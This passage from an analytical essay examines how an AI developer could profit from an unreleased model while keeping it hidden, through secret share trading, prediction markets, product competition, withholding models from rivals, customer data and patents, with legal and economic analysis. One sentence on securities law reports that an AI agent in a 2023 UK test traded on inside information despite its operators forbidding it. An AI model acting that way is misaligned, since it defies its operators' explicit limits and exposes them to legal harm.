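1. **Does the gain depend on outsiders knowing of the capability?** A threat works only if the other side believes it. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that states are more likely to reveal secret military capabilities when someone could duplicate them anyway, and when it is doubtful that the adversary could counter them. There are intermediate options too. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests that a navy could show that it can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding how the missile works. Sellers of secrets have a related difficulty, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described: a buyer can't judge the information without seeing it, and then no longer needs to pay.
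2. **How many outsiders must cooperate?** Each supplier, banker or official who has to understand the plan could talk about it. People who only sell a company ordinary goods don't need to know why it wants them.
3. **What records do counterparties and authorities keep?** Records can reveal a capability long after the event. Once the British archives opened in the 1970s, Hinsley and others could compare decrypts with battles and work out what Ultra had contributed.
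4. **Does visibility grow with scale?** One unexplained success could be luck, but a hundred would need an explanation. In financial markets, large orders also move prices against the trader who places them.

A developer may be able to hide some things but not others. For example, a company might have to put its name on every transaction and still keep its capability secret.

### Two hard cases

A company could use an unreleased AI model to improve its products unusually fast without telling its customers or suppliers why. But anyone can compare one version of a product with the next, and the unusual pace becomes clearer with more releases.

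Outsiders would quickly notice that the company's product was improving, but they would have trouble identifying the cause. The company might have hired better engineers, copied a competitor or bought the same AI tools as everyone else. The cause is hard to identify even when outsiders know the company has a stronger internal model. They can infer from a fast-improving product that the company has some advantage, but not how large its AI lead is.

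A firm that never loses a bid would attract suspicion sooner than one that sometimes loses. It can win contracts without revealing its capability, since only the buyer has to accept its offer. But buyers usually keep the offers, competitors know that they lost, and every new win makes the record look stranger. If five equally good firms compete for each contract, a particular firm has a 0.8% chance of winning three in a row and about a one in ten million chance of winning ten in a row. For a firm with a 60% chance of winning each contract, those chances are about 22% and 0.6%.

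Such a record still wouldn't show that the firm was using AI. Investigators would probably first look for bribery, leaked bids or collusion among competitors. They might find no crime and stop without learning about the capability.

Winning every auction may not be a sign of superior knowledge. When companies bid for something whose value is uncertain, such as an oil field, the winner is often the one that most overestimated its value, which economists call the winner's curse. A firm with better forecasts would let others overpay, so it should lose some auctions. For assets like these, unusually high profits after winning are better evidence of a hidden advantage than the number of wins. But when the lowest bid wins, a firm that really had lower costs could win nearly every time and still make money.

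## Trading on what others do not know

A share trader doesn't need to win a contract, build a factory or persuade a customer. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy a share that looks too cheap, and the seller rarely learns who bought it or why. An unreleased model could give its developer two different advantages as a trader:

- **Better analysis:** the model reads the same filings, news and prices as everyone else and makes more accurate forecasts from them.
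- **Advance knowledge:** the developer knows that its next model will help or hurt other companies, and trades their shares before the public finds out.

A developer could make money every day from an unreleased model's better analysis until other traders have an equally good model. It could also trade on advance knowledge of news, which pays off only when the news comes out but doesn't require a model that is good at finance.

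### The inventor as speculator

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) that inventors can profit by trading on advance knowledge of how their inventions will affect prices. His example is Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying, mostly without success, to stop others from copying it. Whitney could instead have speculated, though he apparently never did. He knew before anyone else that his machine would affect the price of cotton, the value of land that could grow it, and the prospects of the firms that stored and shipped it.

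Hirshleifer separates an invention's technological effects, such as cheaper cotton, from its pecuniary effects, the shifts in wealth caused by price changes. The two can differ greatly in size. A small improvement in locomotives might lead a railway to choose another route, making some landowners rich and ruining others. A new AI model could likewise move share prices far more than its usefulness would justify.

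Hirshleifer also gives an example with two possible futures. A trader with wealth of 200 learns that the better one will happen, spends everything on claims that pay out in that future, at 0.3 each, and then publishes the news. The price rises to 0.5, and the trader's wealth rises to 333. In the simplest version, where people can only exchange what they already have, everyone else together loses what the trader gains. If people can also change what they produce, publishing the news does some good, because they stop investing in the wrong things.

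The trader in the example wants the news to come out, but only after buying. A developer that trades before announcing a model therefore needs to keep its secret for only days or weeks, and it profits from the announcement.

Hirshleifer lists reasons why an inventor might still earn little. The inventor may have little money to trade with, and can't easily sell the information, since anyone could claim to have it. Other events also move prices, so Whitney could not be sure that cotton would get cheaper.

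### How prices moved in 2026

Share prices in 2026 show how large these effects can be. On Friday 30 January, Anthropic released plug-ins that let its Claude Cowork agent automate legal, sales and data work. The following Tuesday, a basket of US software shares fell 6% and an index of financial services firms fell almost 7%. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Move Into Legal Is Sinking Data Services Stocks* puts the total loss at $285 billion. Thomson Reuters fell 16% and LegalZoom nearly 20%, according to *Claude Cowork Plugins Trigger a SaaS Stock Selloff*. Thomson Reuters was obviously exposed, since about half of its revenue came from its legal business.

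On Friday 20 February, Anthropic previewed a tool that finds security flaws in software. Security shares fell for a second day on Monday, and B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost nearly 10% and Tenable lost 12%.

On 27 March, a leak about an unreleased Anthropic model, Capybara, moved share prices within hours. ShareCompare (2026) reported that by mid-afternoon in London, CrowdStrike was down 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks 5.5%, Zscaler 5.6% and Tenable 8.3%. The bank Berenberg noted that Anthropic had not confirmed the model and that the capabilities under discussion were not new in principle.

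Someone who expected a fall could have sold shares short, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later at a lower price. A short position of $100 million in the software basket would have earned about $6 million on 3 February, before costs.

But the causes of these falls are uncertain. Oguh, Indyk and Masoni (2026), in *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks*, report that only some investors blamed the plug-ins for a fall that was already under way. Palo Alto Networks' shares fell in February partly because of weak quarterly results, according to Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare*. Even a developer that knows what its model can do has to guess how investors will react. On one Thursday in 2026, Zscaler fell 11.4% and CrowdStrike 7.5% even though leading security companies were working with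 Anthropic, according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*.

### How much one informed trader can earn

Albert Kyle's 1985 paper *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* has a simple model of the profit from knowing something that others don't. In its one-period version, an informed trader knows a share's eventual value, $v$. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Their combined order is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma_u$ shares. A market maker, who sets the price and takes the other side of every trade, sees only the total order and cannot tell how much of it came from the informed trader.

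Before trading, the market maker knows only that the value is normally distributed around the current price $p_0$, with variance $\Sigma_0$. A large buy order suggests that someone knows the share is cheap, so the market maker raises the price by an amount $\lambda$ for each share in the total order. An informed trader who buys $x$ shares then expects to earn $(v - p_0 - \lambda x)x$. This is largest when $x = (v - p_0)/2\lambda$, which means buying until the expected price has moved halfway to the true value. In equilibrium,

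$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\frac{\sqrt{\Sigma_0}}{\sigma_u}, \qquad \text{expected profit} = \frac{1}{2}\sigma_u\sqrt{\Sigma_0}.$$

Suppose the uncertainty about a share's value, $\sqrt{\Sigma_0}$, is $10, and the random orders have a standard deviation of one million shares. The informed trader's expected profit is then half of one million times $10, or $5 million. Each 100,000 shares in the total order move the price by 50 cents. If the share trades at $100 and the trader knows it is worth $110, the trader buys a million shares, pushes the price to about $105 and makes about $5 on each. Buying two million would push the price to about $110 and leave no profit.

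Trading also gives away information. After one round, the market's uncertainty about the asset's value, measured as variance, has fallen by half. In Kyle's version with continuous trading, the informed trader earns twice as much as in a single round, but by the end the price reflects everything the trader knew.

In this model, the trader's profit depends on how uncertain the value is and how much random trading there is to hide in, so a trader with ten times as much money earns no more from the same information. Secrecy also raises the trader's profit. If the market maker didn't suspect that anyone was well informed and set $\lambda$ at half its proper level, the trader's expected profit in the example would double to $10 million. A market maker who kept losing money would eventually raise $\lambda$, even without learning who was winning or how.

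### Why profits stop growing

Market impact is the price move against a trader that the trader's own orders cause. In Kyle's model it grows in proportion to the order. Studies of real trades usually find that it grows roughly with the square root of the order:

$$I \approx Y\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}},$$

where $Q$ is the size of the order, $V$ is the normal daily trading volume, $\sigma$ is the share's daily volatility and $Y$ is a constant near one. The early part of an order moves the price less than the whole, so the average cost is about two-thirds of the final impact.

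Suppose a model correctly predicts that a share will rise by 1%. The share's daily volatility is 2%, and its daily trading volume is $1 billion. With $Y = 1$, profit depends on order size as follows.

| Order | Average cost of impact | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.42% | $0.58 million |
| $250 million | 0.67% | $0.83 million |
| $400 million | 0.84% | $0.63 million |
| $600 million | 1.03% | loss of $0.20 million |

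The most profitable order is $250 million, so the developer needs more predictions to earn more. If its model could make one this good for each of 500 shares on each of 250 trading days, the developer would make about $104 billion a year. No trading firm has come close to earning that much, so such opportunities must be much rarer, or too small to justify orders this large.

Medallion, a fund run by the quantitative trading firm Renaissance Technologies, is the best real example of this limit. Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market*, gives average returns of 66% a year before fees and 39% after from 1988 to 2018. The fund made a little over $100 billion in that period. Capital was not all that Medallion needed, since Renaissance chose to limit the fund's size. It closed the fund to new outside investors in 1993, later returned the remaining outsiders'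 money, and held the fund at about $10 billion by paying out profits.

A developer that started trading with $10 billion at the beginning of a six-month lead and matched Medallion's average return of 66% a year before fees would earn about $2.9 billion over that lead, because $1.66^{0.5} \approx 1.29$. Few developers could spare $10 billion to trade with, and almost no one has matched Medallion's returns.

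### What AI models have earned so far

The public evidence on AI models as traders is weak, and most of it concerns models much older than those developers now use internally. In autumn 2025 the company Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six public models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives for about two weeks with $10,000 of real money. All six received the same market data and instructions. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%. The other four, including GPT-5, lost between roughly 30% and 60%. One short run with borrowed money can't show whether these results came from skill or luck.

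Researchers can test trading strategies over longer periods by running them on past prices, but a language model may have seen those prices in training, which can make it look better at forecasting than it is. In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that models could recall exact values of economic data from before their training ended. Telling a model to ignore events after a given date did not solve this, and models could often work out which company an anonymised text described.

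Other backtests go wrong because researchers choose a short period or a few famous shares. Li, Kim and colleagues tested trading strategies based on large language models over two decades and more than 100 shares in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025). Most of the advantage that earlier work had reported shrank or disappeared.

Testing a model on live trades after its training ends avoids the memory problem, but it produces results slowly. A developer could run this test on a new model without outsiders seeing the result. Poor scores from older public models are therefore only weak evidence about what an unreleased model could earn.

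### Would the first superhuman system trade in secret?

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, argued in March 2026 that financial markets would be the easiest way to make money fast from a superhuman AI, and that this "beats charging for API access", meaning charging other companies to use the model in their software. gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026) quotes him as saying that a developer that built one would therefore almost certainly "keep it quiet for as long as they could".

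Mollick is right that trading can be a fast way to make money, since it needs no sales staff or product and can turn a profit within days. A developer can also trade without showing anyone the model, whereas selling a product lets customers test it and competitors learn from it.

But a system that is better than people at every task would still face market impact. It couldn't foresee events that depend on chance or on decisions nobody has yet made, and it would compete with firms that own private data and have spent years reducing their trading costs. Mollick's argument requires that perfect reasoning could remove much of the uncertainty about a share, but how much it could remove is unknown.

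Trading would also have to earn more than the alternatives. Leading developers already bring in billions of dollars a year by selling access, though they spend much of that on computing. Investors provide billions more because they can see products and customers. A developer that hid its best model could lose that support, and a rival a few months behind could take its customers. The developer might also prefer to use its computing power for research. These drawbacks would matter less if its system were so far ahead that no rival could catch up.

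A developer does not always have to choose between trading and selling. It could sell an older model while trading with a newer one, then release the newer one later. To trade on advance knowledge of its own launch, it has to release or at least announce something, because the announcement moves the price. Some quiet trading before a launch is therefore plausible, but "almost certainly" overstates the likelihood for a developer that needs customers, investors and a research lead.

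### When trading on a secret is illegal

US law allows people to trade on better information unless they break a duty by doing so. In an insider-trading case, the government must prove that someone bought or sold securities on the basis of material nonpublic information, in breach of a duty of trust and with intent to deceive, according to *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a July 2026 memorandum by Michael, Griswold and colleagues from the law firm Skadden. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to trade. Deciding to keep shares because of inside information generally doesn't count as insider trading.

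A developer does not break insider-trading rules by trading on its model's analysis of public information, even if that analysis is better than anyone else's. Under what lawyers call the mosaic theory, analysts may also combine public facts with private ones that are unimportant on their own.

The price falls of 2026 suggest that investors consider news of a new model important. If so, the legality of trading on advance knowledge of a model depends mainly on who trades and to whom they owe a duty.

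| Who trades | What they trade | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|---|
| A listed developer or its executives | The developer's own shares | Restricted, because they owe a duty to shareholders |
| An employee, for personal profit | Other companies' shares | Probably restricted, if the employer's rules or a duty of confidence cover the trade |
| The developer, for itself | Other companies' shares | Probably allowed, unless it learned the information from a partner in confidence |

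The second and third rows depend on the misappropriation theory, under which a trader commits fraud by secretly using information that belongs to someone else. An employee can defraud the developer this way, but the developer can't defraud itself, so knowing about its own model probably doesn't stop it from trading in a software company that the model threatens. By the same reasoning, Whitney could have bought cotton land. Courts have apparently not tested this reasoning on an AI developer.

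Michael and colleagues warn that a confidentiality agreement with a partner may forbid a developer from using the partner's information for any financial benefit, a duty the developer wouldn't otherwise have. A developer also receives confidential documents when customers put them into its models. Gesmer Updegrove's *AI, MNPI, and the SEC* discusses the harder case of a trading model trained on such data, where no person reads the secret and its effect on a trade is hard to trace. As of July 2026, no reported case had dealt with insider trading by or through an AI model. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would probably look at what the people who built and supervised the model knew. Telling a model not to trade on inside information may not be enough, since an AI agent in a 2023 UK test reportedly did so after its operators had told it not to.

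Brokers and investment advisers must also keep policies to prevent misuse of inside information, and the SEC can penalise them for weak policies even if nobody traded. A developer trading only its own money would probably be neither, so this rule would not apply to it.

### Shadow trading

An employee who knows about an unreleased model would probably trade shares in a competitor or a company in an affected industry rather than the developer's own shares, which may not be listed. Lawyers call this shadow trading, and the only jury verdict on it is under appeal.

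Matthew Panuwat worked at Medivation, a drug company. WilmerHale's *Looking Forward After the SEC's Victory in Shadow Trading Case* (2024) recounts that in August 2016 he bought options on the shares of Incyte, another drug company, minutes after Medivation's chief executive emailed him and others about the company's coming sale to Pfizer. News of the sale raised Incyte's share price too. A jury found Panuwat liable in April 2024. The judge then fined him $321,000, three times his profit, and permanently barred him from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

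Medivation's policy forbade employees to use its inside information to trade in "another publicly traded company", including competitors and partners. The parties disagree about whether the policy covered only the kinds of company it listed. Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that at the appeal hearing on 11 June 2026, Judge VanDyke called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch". Judge Nguyen thought the verdict might stand if there was any evidence that the two companies competed. Akin expects that Panuwat could at most win a new trial. Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat* listed no ruling by 31 July.

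If Panuwat wins because of the policy's wording, whether an AI company's staff may trade on knowledge of an unreleased model would depend largely on the company's own policy. The company could name the industries its models are likely to affect if it wanted to prevent such trading, or leave them out if it wanted its executives to profit. Outsiders might never see the policy.

### Bets on prediction markets

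Prediction markets such as Polymarket let people bet on events, including when a company will release a product. On 27 May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, with using confidential search data to bet on which people would top Google's yearly search rankings. He allegedly spent $2.75 million on about 25 contracts and made about $1.2 million, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026). Online observers had noticed the account's unusual record and guessed that it belonged to a Google insider.

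OpenAI had already fired an employee for using its confidential information to bet on such markets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* adds that analysts flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events, though some of these may have been lucky guesses.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which claims authority over these markets, must show that the trader broke a duty to the source of the information. An employee who bets on an employer's launch date fits this requirement well. But the CFTC's authority partly depends on whether such bets are "swaps", a kind of financial contract. In August a federal appeals court ruled that sports bets are not swaps, contradicting another appeals court's ruling in April, as National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Prediction Markets' Claim That Sports Event Contracts Are "Swaps"* explains.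 A developer that bet on its own launch date would control the result, and lawyers have asked how the CFTC will treat people who can influence the events they bet on. The sums in these markets are too small to matter for a company's power.

### What outsiders could notice

A developer that trades on better analysis has reason to keep its model secret, because it would lose money if market makers learned of the model and became more careful. The example of Renaissance's Medallion fund suggests that the secret could last for years, since people have long known about the fund's profits and still don't know its methods. Trading on advance knowledge of an announcement is harder to hide, because investigators can compare the date of the announcement with the trades.

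Brokers, exchanges and lenders can handle a developer's orders without knowing what produced its forecasts. But they record each trade and the account it came from, and large positions may also require public filings. The developer can therefore hide its capability much more easily than its identity, at least from regulators. A regulator who investigated a run of suspiciously successful trades and found no leaked information might close the case.

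Large trades move prices and reveal part of the information behind them, so a developer that wanted to stay hidden would have to keep its trading too small to make it dominant. During a lead of several months, a developer with a real edge might make hundreds of millions of dollars, or a few billion if it had enough capital and traded as well as the Medallion fund. Investors already give leading developers sums of that size openly, so trading would matter most to a developer that couldn't raise money, or to a few insiders who wanted money that the company's board and investors didn't control.

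## Competing in product markets with a model others cannot buy

A developer could use an unreleased model to make products faster or more cheaply than competitors who have only public models. Profits can grow further in product markets than in share trading, because a software company can often sell to a second customer without lowering the price for the first, while a trader's own orders soon use up the profit on a mispriced share. But making these products would use computing power that could otherwise serve paying customers.

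### Three uses for the same computing power

A developer can use its chips to earn money from a model in three ways. It can sell access to the model, usually charging by the token (a small piece of text that the model reads or writes). It can sell finished work, such as an app. Or it can build its own businesses and keep what they earn.

Chips are scarce enough to make this a real choice. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said it needed more computing power before it could offer the model widely, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*. Developers can also move chips easily between uses. In August, security restrictions cut the computing OpenAI gave to one kind of training on Astra-class models by 59.2% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

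The same document gives a starting point for comparing the three uses. In mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. An engineer who used $600 a day for 20 working days while directing AI agents to build a business app would use $12,000 of tokens at those prices.

The other figures in this example are assumptions. A client would pay $60,000 for the app, and the engineer, sales and support would cost $35,000. If the developer instead launched the app as its own product, it would spend $50,000 on staff and marketing and have a 10% chance of earning $800,000.

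| Use of the same tokens | Expected revenue | Staff, sales and support | Left to pay for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell access | $12,000 | Very little | About $12,000 |
| Sell the finished app | $60,000 | $35,000 | $25,000 |
| Launch its own product | $80,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |

The computing costs the developer the same in each case, so the last column ranks the options. The developer does best with its own product and worst by selling access, but this ranking could easily change. If a rival with an equal model pushed the price of the app down to $45,000, selling finished work would leave only $10,000, and selling access would earn more unless token prices fell too. If the product's chance of success dropped to 5%, the developer would lose an average of $10,000 before paying for any computing.

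A developer that sells finished work also needs people to produce it. To earn $10 billion a year from $60,000 apps, the developer would have to sell about 167,000 of them. If each engineer finished 12 a year, it would need nearly 14,000 engineers. If the model could work without the engineer, who accounts for perhaps $20,000 of the cost of each app, the developer would keep $45,000 per app instead of $25,000. Models are not yet that reliable at OpenAI, where people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

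Selling access is therefore most profitable when rivals have similar models, or when customers know uses for the model that the developer doesn't. Selling finished work is most profitable when clients value the result at far more than the tokens cost and can easily check it. Building a business is most profitable when the advantage is worth much more if only one company has it, and when the developer can reach buyers before its lead ends.

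### The case for keeping the best model

A customer who uses $12,000 of tokens to build an app and sells it for $60,000 keeps whatever remains after paying staff. An AI developer that built the app itself could keep that money. *The Intelligence Layer*, an essay on AI business models, argues that frontier developers could earn lasting profits by doing regulated professional work and taking the margin that firms now make on labour. Each job would also teach the developer about the profession, making its model better at the next one.

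Supporters of this strategy also think it is less risky than selling access to the model. People with access can misuse the model or train a cheaper copy on its answers. Buyers of an app get only the app, so competitors also learn less about the model. But the developer is more responsible for faults in the finished work, a responsibility that a company selling access can often leave to its customers.

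One argument for selling access rather than competing is that customers know their own markets. The owner of a shopping centre usually rents space to shops instead of running them, because shopkeepers know what to stock and whom to hire. Similarly, a bank has licences, records and long relationships with borrowers, which a developer would not get from having a better model. Selling access also lets a developer earn from uses it would not have thought of. OpenAI argues that charging by usage lets customers spend more as they find more value, so the developer still gets part of the gain.

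Another objection is that developers lack distribution, meaning ways to reach buyers. This objection is weak for consumer software, since OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, but stronger for hospitals and factories, which buy slowly and want suppliers they know. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Teases Over 20 Launches At Developer Event* (2026) describes an argument by David George of the venture capital firm a16z, a major investor in OpenAI, that distribution and new kinds of user behaviour matter more than having the best model because customers can switch models easily. If he is right, OpenAI has a strong position in product markets, but an unreleased model adds less to it.

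Rivals can also force a release. Suppose two developers with equally capable models would each earn $10 billion if both kept their models internal. If only one sells access, it earns $14 billion and the other earns $6 billion. If both sell, each earns $8 billion. Each developer does better by selling, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if neither sold.

The market at Astra's launch looked more like a competitive market than a monopoly. Astra was about as capable as Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the benchmarks cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, and it cost users as much as Anthropic's top model. According to Reporter.gr, demand for that Anthropic model had begun to level off as users moved to cheaper ones. If OpenAI had kept Astra internal, many customers could have bought Fable instead. This pressure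 to release would disappear if one developer pulled far ahead, if developers agreed not to release their strongest models, or if governments barred them from doing so.

As with trading, a developer could also sell an older model while building products with the newer one, until a rival catches up.

### What Astra did for OpenAI before its release

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, described this kind of benefit in a post on X on 5 September 2026. He wrote that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it wasn't generally available. He said productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI had moved some planned launches forward by six months, from mid-2027 to DevDay, its developer conference. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces the post in full.

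Sottiaux did not identify the plans or explain how he measured the gain, and he was promoting both Astra and the coming conference. The dates are also imprecise, since mid-2027 is about nine months after DevDay on 29 September. His post is still unusually direct evidence that OpenAI got a commercial advantage from a model that others could not yet buy.

At DevDay, OpenAI announced more than 20 products and features, including file storage and sharing and a set of apps for documents, slides and spreadsheets, both of which compete with products that Microsoft and Google have sold for years. OpenAI also launched Dots, AI agents that remember earlier work and keep working over time. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) compares Dots to several existing agents, including Muse, which Meta had launched three weeks earlier. People had already downloaded Muse more than 3.4 million times, according to an estimate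 that Asianet Newsable cites. Moving plans forward may have helped OpenAI keep up, but the company still had competitors in this market.

Activity in OpenAI's own research was growing quickly too. Agent effort for each human workday rose from 3.1 workdays in mid-August to the 5.7 mentioned earlier. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though they had more computing power. As Amdahl's law would suggest, OpenAI expects the remaining human work to become the bottleneck.

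Research on other companies suggests how large that bottleneck can be. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring the work of engineering teams, analyzed data on more than 10,000 developers in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more code changes than teams that used it little, but completed only 21% more tasks, and reviewing each change took 91% longer. Faros found no significant improvement at the company level. These teams used much weaker models than Astra, but a company using Astra would still need someone to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to buy it.

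### Getting ahead with faster products

A developer that is always six months ahead in models might stay only about six months ahead in products, because its competitors buy each model when it comes out and then speed up too. Liberty asks whether the private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses", and argues that an organisation that uses models well may get more from a slightly weaker model than a slower organisation gets from the best one.

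A lead in AI could compound by lowering the developer's costs. OpenAI's models helped design its Jalapeño chip. Codex, running on Astra, later wrote programs for selected parts of an OpenAI open-weight model, and these programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on the chip as those written by human experts. A developer with cheaper computing could charge less for every product it sells, and a competitor couldn't match those costs just by buying access to Astra. But these results cover only small pieces of a model, so they don't show how much OpenAI's total costs fell.

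### Delaying or refusing access

A developer that sells both a model and products built on it can also hold back competitors who depend on the model. Keeping any model unreleased does this to some extent, because the developer's product teams can use it while competing teams wait. The developer can widen the gap by releasing the model to some customers later than others, or by refusing to supply a competitor.

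OpenAI threatened the last of these in 2026. Cursor was a popular coding tool that ran on models from several developers and competed with OpenAI's Codex. SpaceX, which also owns the rival AI developer xAI, bought Cursor in mid-August for $60 billion. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end Cursor's contract and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* adds that OpenAI also refused to supply Cursor with any new models in the meantime.

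That refusal could have hurt Cursor even without the cut-off, because its users would have been left with older models while Codex users got newer ones. But OpenAI extended Cursor's access on 12 November. On 2 December it agreed to keep supplying the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, with its GPT-6 models, including Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs.

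There is no public proof that OpenAI wanted to weaken a competitor. Its stated concern about contracts may have been the real reason, and the new protections fit that explanation. The reversal also suggests that refusing access is expensive. According to Clubic, TechCrunch guessed that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing, but neither OpenAI nor the competitor has confirmed this. A developer whose model had no close substitute would have more power to refuse, because the competitor could not switch to another supplier as easily.

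### Learning from customers

When customers use a developer's models to work on code, legal documents or plans, they send that material to the developer. The developer could learn from it how to do the customer's job, then sell a competing product. Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, argue that software, legal and financial companies are especially exposed, because what they tell the model is close to what they sell. Dinneen and Vagle also say it is unclear whether any developer is doing this.

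The major developers promise not to train models on business customers' data, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts leave gaps. Anthropic promises not to train models on "Customer Content", which its terms define as what customers submit and the responses they get. Dinneen and Vagle ask whether this definition covers summaries the company makes for itself, or data on how people use the service. They also doubt that the promises clearly stop a developer from using customers' material to build tests or to adjust the instructions that guide a model. Customers would struggle to discover a breach, since only the developer knows what data it used.

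A large lead would make it easier for a developer to change its terms for customers. Anthropic already doesn't offer its Fable 5 model to organisations that require it to keep none of their data. It says that it keeps the data for safety work and does not train on it. Dinneen and Vagle don't claim otherwise, but they see the policy as evidence that a developer with an exceptional model can make customers accept different rules.

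Trade secret law gives customers limited protection. They must identify a specific secret, but the value of thousands of conversations may lie in the general patterns across them. Even if a court found that a developer had trained a model on a secret, removing that secret from the weights would be difficult.

Some know-how never appears in a customer's prompts. A lawyer may know which judge dislikes long filings, for example, but never type it. Customers can also keep their prompts from the developer by running open-weight models on their own computers. A developer that sells finished work doesn't need to learn from other companies' conversations, because its own staff and agents see which jobs go wrong and how to fix them.

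### What antitrust law reaches

US antitrust law allows a company to become dominant by making better products. The Sherman Act, the main federal law on monopolies, prohibits a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals. A developer that used a secret model to build the best accounting software would probably break no antitrust law, even if every competitor went out of business.

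The law also gives companies wide freedom to choose whom they supply. The Supreme Court made one exception in *Aspen Skiing* (1985), where a company that owned three of a resort's four ski mountains stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. In *Trinko* (2004), the Court described that case as at or near the limit of liability. A developer that ends a profitable contract with a competitor is closer to the exception than one that never offered its newest model to anyone. In either case, the plaintiff would first have to show that the developer had a monopoly, or a dangerous chance of gaining one, which is hard to prove while several companies sell similar models.

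Dinneen and Vagle conclude that US law gives customers little protection against a developer that learns from them. If the developer makes access conditional on sharing data, federal law generally treats this as a matter between supplier and customer. If the developer later enters the customer's market, the law usually treats that as more competition. The customer has a claim only if the developer is dangerously close to monopolising that market. California's Unfair Competition Law can reach harm earlier, but its remedies are weak.

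European law forbids a dominant company from exploiting its customers. The European Commission investigated Amazon for using private data about sellers on its marketplace to compete with them, and Amazon promised to stop. The EU later put a similar rule into its Digital Markets Act, but the Commission has left AI services off the list of services the act covers. Ordinary EU investigations can take years, much longer than any lead over public models has lasted so far.

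If a developer bought its competitors instead of outselling them, it might have to notify the authorities before a merger.

### Dominance is easier to see than its cause

Competitors would notice a developer taking their customers long before it controlled the market. They could compare products and prices, and a company like Cursor knows when a supplier refuses it a model. But they would struggle to trace the developer's success to an unreleased model, as they would with any product that improves unusually fast. Sottiaux explained Astra's role only once the model was reaching customers. It is even harder to detect a developer learning from its customers' data, because the resulting product may just look well designed.

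Developers have less reason here than in trading to hide that their success comes from their own model. A developer that says its model improved its products is also advertising the model, and investors may pay for the lead. If accused of illegal monopoly, it could defend itself by showing that it succeeded through better technology. A developer would have the most reason for secrecy if it had broken its promises about customer data, or if it expected governments to intervene because of the size of its lead.

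## Owning inventions through patents, spinouts and subsidiaries

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for 20 years from the filing date. The owner keeps that right even after rivals have equally good AI models, so a developer could use patents to turn a lead of a few months into up to two decades of income. It wouldn't need to make or sell products itself, because it could license or sell the patents.

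Patents also suit a developer that wants to hide its model. A US applicant must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person in the field to make and use it, but need not explain how anyone thought of it. For a drug, the applicant must give the chemical structure, a way to make it and some evidence that it could work, but can leave out that a model chose the molecule from a million candidates. Under US law since 1952, the way someone made an invention also cannot count against its patentability.

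### From filing to grant

If two people independently make the same invention, the first to file for a US patent generally wins. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) normally keeps an application confidential for 18 months, then publishes it. An examiner compares the application with earlier patents and publications, known as the prior art, and may make the applicant narrow the claims, the numbered statements that define what the patent covers. The process often takes more than two years.

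Suppose a developer with a six-month lead files a patent application on 1 January 2027. Rivals would have an equally capable model in July 2027, but outsiders would not normally see the application until July 2028.

An applicant can ask the USPTO not to publish its patent application. According to the USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication*, the applicant must certify on filing that it has not sought, and does not intend to seek, protection for the invention in any country that publishes applications at 18 months. Most large patent offices publish at 18 months, so the developer would give up patents in Europe, China and Japan to keep the invention secret for longer, and the secrecy would end anyway when the US patent issued. For a drug with a worldwide market, the extra secrecy would not be worth losing those patents.

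### The inventor has to be human

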